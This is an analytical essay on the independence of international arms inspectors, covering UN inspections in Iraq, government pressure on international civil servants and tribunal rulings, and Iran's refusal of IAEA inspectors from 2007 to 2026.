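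### Why Iraq was not a clean experiment

UNMOVIC did very well on access and accuracy. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no UN inspector had visited before. Iraq, which had often obstructed UNSCOM, did not keep UNMOVIC out of any of them. UNMOVIC found no stocks of banned weapons or factories for them, and later searches supported its findings.

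Iraq had a much stronger reason than the UN contracts to admit inspectors in 2002. American and British forces were gathering near its borders, and the Council had unanimously threatened it with serious measures. In 1998 the Council had been divided, which *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999) noted in explaining UNSCOM's collapse. Iraq could expect an American invasion if it turned inspectors away, whoever paid them. The new staffing removed one of its excuses for refusing, but it is impossible to say how much that mattered beside the threat of war.

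UNMOVIC also had far less to find. UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors had already overseen the destruction of most of the weapons, and Iraq had destroyed others itself. Even an incompetent inspectorate searching Iraq in early 2003 would have correctly reported no stocks of nerve agent. Better evidence of UNMOVIC's skill is that it discovered missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had begun destroying them when it had to leave.

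Its independence is easier to judge. Arms Control Today says that UNMOVIC credibly refuted American claims that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories and drones for spreading germs, and that it ignored Washington's attempts to discredit it. UNMOVIC also kept asking Iraq to explain missing anthrax and nerve agent, which did not suit Baghdad. One would hope for this from international civil servants, and an inspectorate full of people on American salaries would have had more trouble convincing others that it was neutral.

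Still, people employed by governments can also report unwelcome facts. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the same weapons with fairly free access and for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC. Although it had every reason to hope to find them, it did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. Its members may have been no less honest than Blix's inspectors, but if they had announced finding hidden weapons, governments that had opposed the war would have had good reason to doubt them. UN inspectors could have persuaded those governments more easily.

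Speed is one of the strongest arguments for lent experts, but UNMOVIC's experience provides almost no evidence about it. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years after its creation, and the review treats the delay as an advantage because it allowed time for training. UNSCOM had people in Iraq within two months of its creation. Nobody knows how many qualified inspectors UNMOVIC could have hired in two months, but it would probably have had to borrow many from governments.

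A new inspectorate could borrow experts from governments for its first year, have them train the staff it had hired, and offer UN contracts to the best of the borrowed experts before their loans ended. This is roughly what happened in Iraq by accident, except that the borrowing lasted eight years. The difficulty would be ending the loans on time, since governments that gain influence by lending experts may be happy to continue.

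### Cost-free experts at the IAEA today

The IAEA still uses lent experts, though in a more limited way than UNSCOM did. Its safeguards department gets many of them through support programmes run by some 20 governments and the European Commission. The United States started the first programme in 1977 and is the largest supporter. Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, helps manage the American programme and recruit Americans for it. Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China also have programmes.

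Most of these experts work in Vienna, where they support the inspectors by developing measuring instruments, writing software, analysing information and designing training. For such work, the Agency may need a rare skill for only two or three years. Because the Agency's policy is not to pay inspectors from donations, its regular staff carry out most inspections.

This protects inspected states from the most visible form of foreign influence, but not necessarily from the most useful one. In the Post's account of the camera operation in Iraq, the important people were technicians whom few Iraqis would have considered inspectors. Similarly, a lent programmer who maintains a safeguards database could learn about many countries without visiting them, and a state's right to refuse inspectors would not keep him away from the files about it. The Agency has to protect those files itself, by limiting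 what each expert can open and having its own staff check the work.

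## When a staff member's own government applies pressure

Limiting which files a lent expert can open guards against experts who are willing to help their governments. But a government may also put pressure on an official who wants to stay independent. Suppose the Portuguese government asks Ana Duarte, an OPCW official, to drop an inquiry. She refuses, so it asks the OPCW not to renew her contract. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the OPCW to take such an instruction, but if it does so anyway, Duarte needs a judge who can review the decision.

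National courts will usually dismiss a staff member's case against an international organisation, because such organisations have immunity. Administrative tribunals hear staff disputes instead. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) covers the IAEA and the OPCW, and the UN has its own system. In these tribunals, an official can sue only her employer, not the government that put pressure on it.

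### The American loyalty investigations

In October 1952 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings in New York on whether Americans on the UN staff were Communists. Many witnesses refused to answer, citing their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, asked three lawyers for advice. They told him that anyone who refused to answer such questions was unsuitable for the UN, and he dismissed the staff who still refused.

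Lie had been helping the American government since 1949, when the State Department began secretly telling him which American staff and applicants it objected to. This gave the United States much of the control over its own nationals that UN members had refused to give governments in 1945. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied for jobs there. Lie let FBI agents question and fingerprint staff inside the headquarters. Hammarskjöld, who succeeded him that April, made them leave.

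As Hammarskjöld told his Oxford audience, the drafters of the UN Charter foresaw that officials might need immunity for their official acts when their duties conflicted with their own country's position. But the senators asked about party membership and friendships, which were not official acts and often dated from before the witnesses joined the UN.

Twenty-one of the Americans who lost their jobs appealed to the UN's tribunal, which decided in favour of 11 of them in August 1953. The tribunal held that using a constitutional right to stay silent was not in itself serious misconduct. It ordered the UN to take back four people, but Hammarskjöld declined, so it awarded them money instead. The awards to the 11 totalled $179,420. The United States opposed paying, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the Assembly could refuse to pay.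 The Court answered in July 1954 that it could not.

The Assembly had meanwhile made reinstatement less likely for everyone. In December 1953 it allowed the Secretary-General to pay compensation instead of reinstating a staff member if he thought that was in the UN's interest, and it normally capped the compensation at two years' pay. In 1955 it set up a committee of governments that could ask the Court to review the tribunal's judgments.

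The ILO's tribunal took a firmer line on a similar dispute at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. UNESCO's American director-general, Luther Evans, had refused to renew the contracts of several American staff who would not answer questions from a US loyalty board. In 1955 the tribunal held that the head of an international organisation could not help a government carry out its policy in this way. It ordered UNESCO to withdraw the refusals or pay compensation.

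In 1984 a US federal appeals court held that the loyalty check the US government required of David Ozonoff, a doctor who had applied to the World Health Organization, violated his right to free speech. This may have been the most useful ruling for later applicants. An official whose home state has independent courts can hope for a similar ruling, but one from a dictatorship has no such recourse and is likely to face harsher pressure.

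### Romania and the IAEA

Rosescu, a Romanian, worked for a verification body, the IAEA, on a fixed-term contract. His government opposed an extension, and the Agency let him go. According to the United Nations summary of the ILO tribunal's Judgment 431, of 11 December 1980, the Agency had given a member state's interests more weight than its own. The tribunal found this to be a misuse of authority and awarded Rosescu compensation.

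This was a strong ruling, because an organisation normally needs little reason to let a fixed-term contract run out. The finding of misuse means the Agency had the power to end the contract but used it for the wrong purpose. A government can still tell the Director General, for instance, that one of its nationals has lied about his qualifications. The Director General must then decide whether keeping the person would harm the Agency.

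Rosescu still left, as Romania had wanted. The Agency paid the compensation, and all its members contribute to its budget, so Romania bore almost none of the cost of a decision it had asked for.

### A Soviet official who broke with Moscow

Vladimir Yakimetz had a weaker position than Rosescu because his government had lent him to the UN. The facts come from the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987). In 1977 a Soviet diplomat recommended Yakimetz for a post in the UN's Russian translation service. He later moved to a planning office, where his superiors thought highly of him. When his five-year contract ended in December 1982, the UN extended it for one year on terms that described him as seconded from the Soviet government.

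By early 1983 Moscow was apparently planning to replace Yakimetz. It had chosen a successor and wanted him to come home and help train that person, but the UN refused him leave. On 8 February the head of his office told him of his intention to ask for another extension. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from the Soviet foreign ministry. He assured the UN that he would keep doing his job.

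The UN instead put him on paid leave and barred him from its buildings. Three months after the ban, it promoted him. In November 1983, on instructions from the Secretary-General's office, it told him that his contract would end in December. Nobody had consulted the head of his office, who had just offered to recommend an extension and who called the decision "extraordinary".

The UN gave conflicting explanations. In a letter of 21 December, it told Yakimetz that, because he was on secondment, he could not expect a renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". A senior aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that Soviet consent was essential and that "the Soviets refused". On the day the article appeared, a spokesman for the Secretary-General said that Yakimetz was free to apply for any position, including his old one. Yakimetz applied five days later.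 He said he never received a reply, and the UN did not contradict him.

Yakimetz's legal case rested on a 1982 General Assembly decision that staff who had completed five years of good service on fixed-term contracts were to receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. He argued that the UN could not have considered him properly if it thought that Moscow had a veto. The UN told the tribunal that there was no veto, and that the Secretary-General had weighed all the circumstances, including conflicting representations from two governments.

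In June 1984 the tribunal found against Yakimetz. It accepted that the Secretary-General could have given him a career post, but inferred, mainly from the letter of 21 December, that the Secretary-General had considered doing so and decided against it. It criticised the Secretary-General for not making this clear earlier. The tribunal's president, Endre Ustor, went further and thought that a lent official could not move to any other kind of appointment without his government's consent. Arnold Kean, who dissented, thought the UN had made fundamental mistakes and would have set its decision aside.

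The committee of governments created in 1955 then sent the judgment to the International Court of Justice. The Court considered only whether the tribunal had failed to deal with a question before it or had misread the UN Charter, not whether the UN had treated Yakimetz fairly. In May 1987 it answered no to both questions. The vote on the Charter question was 11 to 3, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987).

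The main weakness in the tribunal's reasoning was that it accepted the Secretary-General's word that he had considered Yakimetz. The International Court of Justice acknowledged that the tribunal had not required him to explain when or how, but did not regard this as an error about the Charter. Schwebel (1987), one of the dissenting judges, argued that the letter of 21 December expressly excluded the consideration that the tribunal claimed to find in it. Schwebel was American and the Soviet judge voted with the majority, as Khrushchev might have expected, but the other two dissenters were British and Norwegian.

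Yakimetz's lawyers could cite Rosescu's victory four years earlier. The UN's tribunal held that Yakimetz's case was different because nobody had alleged that the Secretary-General sought instructions from a government, and there was no evidence that he had put a government's wishes first. The aide's remark to the newspaper looks like some evidence that he had, but the tribunal did not discuss it. An organisation may therefore fare better in court if it lists a government's objection among several considerations than if it openly gives way.

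In an earlier case, Estabial, the UN had openly limited a post to candidates from French-speaking African countries. The tribunal held that this put geography ahead of merit, contrary to the Charter. It found Yakimetz's case harder because the UN denied excluding him, so he had to prove that it had.

The judgment also suggested that an official could damage her prospects by cutting ties with the government pressing her. The tribunal quoted a "widely held belief" that people who broke with their countries no longer met the conditions for UN employment. The International Court of Justice pointed out that this was only the opinion of some delegates in 1953 and that the General Assembly had never adopted it. The Court also found that the passage had not decided the case. Even so, an official considering asylum would have had good reason to worry about it.

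In Judgment 482 (1990), the UN's tribunal considered the cases of Qiu and two colleagues, Chinese staff members whom the UN had treated as seconded, or on loan, from their government. The tribunal asked whether there had been a genuine loan on terms that the government, the UN and the official had all agreed, and found that there had not. A home state's say over an extension depends on that agreement. If a government could create a secondment just by describing its nationals as seconded, it could claim a veto over all their careers.

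### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 the OPCW's member states dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, under pressure from the United States. Bustani was Brazilian, so the pressure did not come from his own government. His dismissal still shows how limited a Director-General's protection is, and a junior inspector depends on the Director-General to help her resist pressure from her own government.

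The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records that the member states reappointed Bustani by acclamation in May 2000, for a second term lasting until May 2005, and that the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign in February 2002. The United States accused him of mismanaging money, hiding information and ruining staff morale. Bustani rejected the charges and told the tribunal that the member states had bowed to political pressure. Many of his supporters thought the United States really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have given OPCW inspectors a role there while Washington was considering war.

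The United States first took a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the Executive Council. On 21 March, 17 members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the required two thirds of all members. The United States then had the full Conference called into special session, where only votes for or against counted. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The 48 were fewer than half of the states that took part, but far more than two thirds of those that voted for or against. Governments that wanted neither to defend Bustani nor to offend the United States could therefore allow his dismissal by abstaining.

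Before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, the OPCW argued that Bustani was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review. The tribunal rejected both arguments. The convention places the Director-General under the same duty of independence as the inspectors, so he was an international civil servant too. Ending his appointment early was an administrative decision, even if the reasons for it were political.

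On the merits, the tribunal held that a limited term helps protect the head of an organisation. If member states could end the term whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". It accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such procedure, and the stated reason for his dismissal, a lack of confidence in him, was extremely vague.

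The tribunal delivered its judgment in July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote. It set aside Bustani's dismissal and ordered the OPCW to pay him what he would have earned until May 2005, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and his successor, the Argentine diplomat Rogelio Pfirter, had by then been in office for a year.

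Bustani's career recovered because the Brazilian government that took office in January 2003 wanted him and sent him to London as ambassador. An official in a dispute with her own government has no such post to return to.

### Why winning rarely brings the job back

In several of these disputes, the official resisted the pressure but the head of the organisation yielded to it. Lie dismissed the Americans, Evans refused to renew other Americans' contracts at UNESCO, and the IAEA let Rosescu go. Staff independence therefore seems to depend heavily on a few leaders, who also need governments to fund their organisations and, in many cases, to reappoint them.

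But officials who resist are more likely to end up in court than those who comply. If Duarte had dropped the inquiry, Lisbon would have had no reason to ask for her removal, and she would have had nothing to sue over. The judgments are good evidence of what happens after a refusal, but nobody can use them to estimate how many officials give in.

The tribunals mainly protect contracts and fair procedure. They can annul a decision, but no ruling in the cases above clearly put anyone back in the post. By the time a tribunal rules, someone else usually has the job, and a director who has just lost the case may not want to work with the person who won it. The UN's two present tribunals, which replaced the old one in 2009, must still let the organisation pay compensation instead of reversing a dismissal, and the normal limit is still two years' pay. A large organisation can lose much less money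 by paying this than by quarrelling with a major contributor.

Fixed-term contracts give home states regular opportunities to apply pressure, because the organisation can remove a staff member by letting the contract expire. Rosescu and Yakimetz both lost their posts when a contract came up for extension. The IAEA's first contract usually lasts three years, so a government would have its first such opportunity within that time.

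### Passports, families and pensions

A tribunal that can hear only complaints against an organisation cannot order a government to stop pressuring a staff member. Yakimetz had also complained about Moscow's plan to replace him, and the International Court of Justice noted that the tribunal had no power to rule on a member state's conduct. Governments therefore have little to fear from such tribunals when they use the following methods of pressure.

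A government can stop its nationals from travelling. In 1985 a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania then kept him from going to Geneva to present it. Mazilu was an expert on a mission for the UN, not a staff member, but he too had a treaty right to work without interference. The International Court of Justice confirmed in December 1989 that the treaty protected him even in his own country. Its opinion was only advisory, and the revolution that overthrew the Romanian government a week later helped him much more.

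Going home can also be dangerous. In 1979 Poland arrested Alicja Wesołowska, a UN secretary who had stopped in Warsaw on her way to a post in Mongolia. A military court sentenced her to seven years in prison for espionage, and she was released in 1984. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the president of the international police organisation Interpol, disappeared on a trip to China, where he was also a vice-minister. Interpol received and accepted his resignation within two weeks. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. He may have been guilty, but Interpol had no way to tell whether he had resigned freely.

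An official who stays abroad may still have parents or children in their home country. The government can put pressure on the official without openly threatening these relatives, for example by delaying a passport or a university place. The official may never be able to prove the reason for the delay, so no tribunal could do much with a complaint, even if it had the power to hear it.

A government can influence its nationals for longer through money and their later careers. The Soviet Union made many of its nationals at the UN hand over part of their salaries. Under agreements from the early 1980s, the UN's pension fund could transfer the pension rights of departing Soviet staff to the Soviet state. Many of these staff later complained that they had received little or nothing in return. As Hammarskjöld had warned, an official lent by a government usually depends on that government for their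 next job. Yakimetz could escape this pressure only by giving up his career in the foreign ministry.

Another state can offer protection, as the United States did when it granted Yakimetz asylum. But an official who accepts it depends on that state for her right to stay. If she is an inspector, other governments may suspect that she now works for that state, and they can refuse her without having to prove it.

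## What refusals have done to inspections in Iran, Iraq and Syria

Iran's refusals of inspectors are the best documented of any state's, and they help show how much harm refusals do. Its refusal of a small number of inspectors in 2023 appears to have done more damage than its refusal of a large number in 2007. Iraq and Syria refused inspectors without any right to do so, and the inspectorates there reacted more sharply than the IAEA did to Iran's refusals.

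### Thirty-eight inspectors in 2007

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran because it would not stop enriching uranium. A month later Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors, less than a fifth of the Agency's pool for Iran, which had more than 200 people according to The Irish Times' *Iran bans 38 nuclear inspectors*. Lewis (2007), in *Two Can Play at This Game*, identified the 38 as French, British, German and Canadian nationals.

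*Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors* (Iran Watch, 2007) includes a news agency report in which an anonymous Iranian diplomat explained the ban. He said that Iran had a legal right to refuse inspectors at any time, and that inspectors from countries behind the sanctions would stay out until those countries changed their policy. He also said that Iran had earlier asked the Agency to blacklist a Belgian inspector, whom he accused of leaking confidential information. The diplomat was right about the law, but if the ban depended on governments' policies, it had little to do with how the 38 inspectors had behaved.

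The IAEA wrote to Iran asking it to reconsider, but in public it played down the loss. Fleming (2007) said in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* that enough inspectors remained for the Agency to do its work. The Agency had a motive to sound calm, since complaining publicly would have shown Iran that the ban hurt. However, a diplomat who knew the Agency's work in Iran told the press much the same thing. He believed that only a few of the 38 barred inspectors were Iran specialists who helped prepare the sensitive reports for the Board.

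### Two inspectors and a disputed report

Iran barred two more inspectors in 2010 after they reported what they called undeclared nuclear experiments. Iran said they had misreported what they saw. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, expressed full confidence in both inspectors, according to the Associated Press (2010).

Iran had by then banned more than 40 inspectors in four years, according to the Associated Press. Some Western governments on the Board thought this might breach Iran's safeguards agreement. Amano told the Board that Iran's repeated objections to experienced inspectors hampered inspections. His wording was close to that of the rule that lets a Director General refer refusals to the Board. But he also told reporters that safeguards were still effective, and the Board does not seem to have acted on the refusals.

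Amano said that the problem was "not the number of inspectors, but the quality and experience". The Associated Press reported that by then Iran was accepting no inspectors from Germany or the five permanent members of the Security Council. IAEA officials said that people from those five countries, which all have nuclear weapons, could recognise signs of weapons research in a way that the Agency could not teach.

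The 2007 ban denied access to 38 inspectors because of what their governments had done. The case of the two inspectors is more troubling, even though it involved far fewer people, because they lost their access over what they had written. Any colleague with a doubtful finding about Iran would have seen that reporting it could have the same result. Iran may conceivably have been right that the report contained a mistake, but it removed the inspectors without waiting for anyone else to check.

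### The withdrawals of September 2023

On 13 September 2023 more than 60 countries demanded answers from Iran at a meeting of the IAEA's Board. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany threatened a new resolution against it. On 16 September Iran told the Agency it was withdrawing the designations of several inspectors. It had withdrawn another inspector's designation shortly before.

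The IAEA did not publish a number, but press reports put it at eight. A diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors and that there were no Americans or British left on the team to remove, as RFE/RL's *Iran Withdraws Designation Of Three IAEA Nuclear Inspectors* relates. (Iran must have started accepting French and German nationals again at some point after 2010.)

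The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reacted much less calmly than his predecessors had. He said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, who had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement permitted this, but strongly condemned it.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, responded in October that the inspectors came from three European countries that had repeatedly taken hostile positions, according to Iran Daily's *IAEA inspectors expelled over their countries’ hostile stances*. The article also reports him as saying that these inspectors had not visited Iran for several years and that the Agency still had 127 approved inspectors in Iran. The three countries presumably included Britain, which conflicts with the diplomat's account that no British inspectors were left.

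Grossi replied in his November 2023 report to the Board, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. He called it extreme and unjustified to remove inspectors because of what their countries had said, and described Iran's stance as unprecedented. The claim that it was unprecedented is hard to accept, because the Iranian diplomat had given almost the same reason in 2007. Grossi's objection to the reason itself is stronger. A French inspector has no say in how France votes, so she can't avoid the ban by doing her job fairly. The ban puts pressure on her government and treats her as its representative, which her contract forbids her to be.

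### Six per cent of the list, a third of the experts

Eslami wanted people to compare the loss with the whole list of inspectors, but Grossi compared it with the core group, of which it was a much larger share.

It is not clear whether Eslami counted his 127 inspectors before or after the withdrawals, but Iran removed about 6 per cent of the total either way (eight of 127, or 6.3 per cent, if before, and eight of 135, or 5.9 per cent, if after).

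If all eight inspectors belonged to the core group and made up "about one third" of it, the fraction Grossi gave, the group had about 24 members and 16 were left. Each of the 16 would have had to do 50 per cent more work to make up for the loss. The total of 24 is an estimate, because Grossi's fraction was approximate and the figure of eight came from the press. If only six of the eight were in the core group, it had about 18 members. In either case, Iran removed about 6 per cent of the people on the list and about 33 per cent of those who knew its enrichment plants best.

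The expertise was probably so concentrated because few countries enrich uranium on an industrial scale. France, Germany, Britain and the United States all do, and Iran was now excluding all four nationalities. That ruled out many of the people who could have worked in an enrichment plant at home, though it hardly shortened a list of inspectors drawn from dozens of countries.

In June 2025, Iran was still pointing to the large number of inspectors it had approved. It argued in a note circulated by the IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that removing a few "pales in importance". But inspectors are not interchangeable, and losing a few can matter even when many remain, just as a hospital with 127 doctors has a problem if it loses eight of its 24 surgeons.

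Eslami's claim that the eight inspectors had not visited for years would weaken the Agency's complaint if true. Grossi said they had done essential work at the enrichment plants, but he gave no dates. Neither side has published a record of visits, and the Agency treats the details of designations as confidential. But even an inspector who has not travelled recently is useful as a reserve, especially if a plant suddenly changes how it operates.

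### What the remaining inspectors could still do

The IAEA reported in November 2023 that the withdrawals directly and seriously affected its ability to work effectively, particularly at the enrichment plants. It repeated this almost word for word in its reports of November 2024 and February 2025. None of the three reports identifies an inspection the Agency had to cancel or a question it could not answer because the eight inspectors were missing.

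The Agency was evidently still able to weigh and measure Iran's uranium after losing a third of its core group of inspectors. *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) describes a report from two months after the withdrawals that gave Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as 128 kilograms. (Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent.) The report also covered the number of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. By 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the Agency estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms and had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, or 98 per cent.

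Specialists matter more when a measurement is unexpected. Inspectors had earlier found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent at one of Iran's plants, far above the 60 per cent it was producing. A brief fluctuation in the machines might cause this, or an operator might be experimenting with material for a bomb. To judge which is more likely, an inspector has to know how a cascade, a linked group of centrifuges, behaves when someone changes its settings. Before September 2023, the Agency found that the information Iran provided was not inconsistent with Iran's explanation. Outsiders cannot tell whether less experienced teams later missed something similar.

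The eight inspectors kept their jobs, and nothing in the rules on designation stopped them from advising colleagues from Vienna, so the Agency lost their observations in Iran but not all of their expertise. Iran was also already hiding a good deal in other ways. It had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and had kept inspectors away from the workshops that make centrifuge parts. The Agency therefore could not say how many centrifuges Iran had. Eight more French and German experts would not have helped, because the workshops were closed to inspectors of every nationality.

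### Four replacements who never arrived

The Agency first tried to get the same inspectors back. On 31 October 2023 Grossi wrote to Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, and cited the article of Iran's safeguards agreement on referring refusals to the Board. Eslami replied that this concern was "not compelling" and had no legal basis, but said he was exploring ways to meet the request.

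The four Western governments had also protested on 19 September. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), they demanded that Iran reverse its decision immediately and promised to respond once Director General Grossi had reported further. He did so in November, but the Board took no action, perhaps partly because he was still discussing the inspectors' return with Iran.

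On 5 June 2024, the Board passed a resolution that called on Iran, among other things, to reverse the withdrawals. Eslami wrote to Grossi the next day that Iran had considered the request carefully and that its position "will remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024).

Iran made its only real offer that November, when Grossi visited Tehran and it agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. If the core group had fallen from 24 to 16, these four would have restored half the loss. In its *U.S. Statement, Agenda Item 4, IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, the United States hoped that Iran would formally accept them. It was more sceptical in a joint statement with its three European allies, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2024). The four governments pointed out that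 Iran had not reversed the withdrawals and told it to stop holding out promises of future talks.

On 21 November the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The Agency proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran refused all of them four days later. In its letter, quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran blamed developments before the Board's meeting for damaging its joint efforts with the Agency.

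Iran implied in its letter that the Agency would have got its four inspectors if the Board had not passed the resolution. But Iran had promised only to consider them, and it had already refused to change its position for more than a year, including the months when the Board did nothing. It is therefore unclear whether the Board lost a real chance of getting the inspectors accepted.

In the same month, Iran accepted more frequent and more intensive inspections at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant where it had just sharply increased production. Fordow was its most sensitive plant, and the four inspectors it turned away would have been well placed to understand what they saw there. This is probably the clearest evidence that a state can refuse particular inspectors without closing its sites, and that a count of inspections would not reveal such refusals.

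Iran's diplomats wrote in June 2025 that Iran was ready to accept new designations. A few days earlier, Eslami had said that Iran might accept American inspectors from the Agency if it reached a deal with the United States (Iran Daily, *Iran may allow US inspectors of IAEA if deal reached*). War broke out before either offer led to anything.

Grossi seems never to have formally referred the refusals to the Board, though his letter came close. The Board's call in June 2024 showed that it knew about the problem, but the call carried no penalty. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, but it based this finding on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material, not on the refusals. By then Grossi would have had a better case for a referral than in 2023, because Iran had both withdrawn its acceptance of inspectors and rejected their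 proposed replacements, which fits the words "repeated refusal" more easily than a single letter does.

### When Iran closed the sites

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began. Its November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), records that it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June. Iran did not expel them, but on 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Since then the dispute has been about which sites any inspector may enter. Even if Iran had restored the designations of all eight inspectors that summer, they could not have gone to Fordow.

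Access improved for a while after September 2025, when Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By Iran's count, the Agency had carried out 11 inspections by early November, none of them at a bombed site. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, states that the Agency had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the reporting period and could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Davenport had estimated that 128 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium was about enough for three nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. By that measure, the last known stock would be enough for about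 ten. The Agency aims to be able to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it has now been unable to check this stock for almost 18 months. The report does not mention the inspectors Iran had refused, whose absence had become a minor problem.

The standoff has seemed close to ending at least once. On 22 June 2026, US Vice-President JD Vance announced Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, according to Axios' *Iran to allow UN nuclear inspectors back in, Vance says* (2026). Grossi was confident that a visit would happen soon. But an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran would decide such matters only as part of a final agreement that ended all sanctions, as WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran* reports.

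Iran has since added conditions. In August Eslami said that the Agency could not inspect the damaged sites until there was an approved procedure for wartime inspections, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Benari's *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (2026) reports that on 30 November Eslami insisted that the Agency condemn the attacks before demanding access.

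Grossi has continued to ask Iran to admit inspectors. In September he told the Board that the Agency had been unable to carry out its safeguards responsibilities (The Jerusalem Post), and in October he urged Iran at the UN Security Council to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the Board's November meeting he said that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at Bushehr. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, adds that the four Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling and said that Grossi saw no technical reason why inspectors could not go to the bombed plants. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

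Iran has a serious argument for refusing inspections of the bombed plants. An accurate report on what survived at Fordow would be useful to anyone planning to bomb it again, and the Agency shares such reports with a Board on which the United States sits. The argument is weaker for the 13 sites that the attacks of June 2025 spared. Three of these are at Bushehr, and the Agency had not visited any of the other ten in the months before its June 2026 report.

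The refused experts may matter again if inspectors return. The Agency has lost track of the uranium at the bombed plants, and someone will have to work out from wrecked machines and old records what was there and what is missing. Inspectors who knew those plants before September 2023 would be among the best people for the job, but Iran could still refuse all of them.

### Iraq's ban on Americans

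Iraq also rejected inspectors of one nationality, but it had no right to do so. The Security Council had required it to give UNSCOM unconditional access, and UNSCOM chose its own teams. On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with American inspectors and gave those in the country a week to leave. It had some reason to think this would go unpunished. Six days earlier the Council had threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling, but five of its 15 members, including Russia, France and China, had abstained.

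UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, refused to send teams without Americans. He kept sending mixed teams to Iraqi sites, and when the Iraqis stopped the Americans at the gate, the whole team turned back. If the others had gone in, Iraq would in effect have been choosing his staff, and it could have objected to the British next.

On 12 November the Council unanimously condemned Iraq and imposed the travel ban. Iraq responded the next day by expelling the Americans. Butler then withdrew nearly everyone else, leaving a small group to look after the Baghdad office. Meanwhile the United States sent more aircraft and ships to the Gulf. Russia negotiated with Iraq and offered to help it get sanctions lifted, and on 20 November Iraq agreed to take all the inspectors back. The Americans returned with their colleagues the following day.

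Butler got what he wanted within about three weeks, far better than the IAEA has managed with Iran. But while inspections were blocked, he reported that Iraq had moved equipment out of sight of UNSCOM's cameras and had apparently tampered with some of the cameras. Iraq said it was protecting the equipment from an American attack. In January 1998 Iraq blocked inspectors again, saying that a team led by Scott Ritter had too many American and British members.

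It is also hard to know how much credit the withdrawal itself deserves. Iraq faced the threat of bombing and a Council that had united against it, and a friendly government had something to offer it. Iraq also needed UNSCOM more than it was willing to admit, because the Council would lift the oil embargo only after UNSCOM reported that the banned weapons were gone.

### A visa for Damascus

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and a special OPCW team began to check its declaration the following year. The team held its 24th round of consultations in Damascus in February 2021. At the next round, it wanted to ask why samples from large storage containers at a declared site had contained a chemical warfare agent. Syria refused a visa to the team's leading technical expert and asked the OPCW to send someone else.

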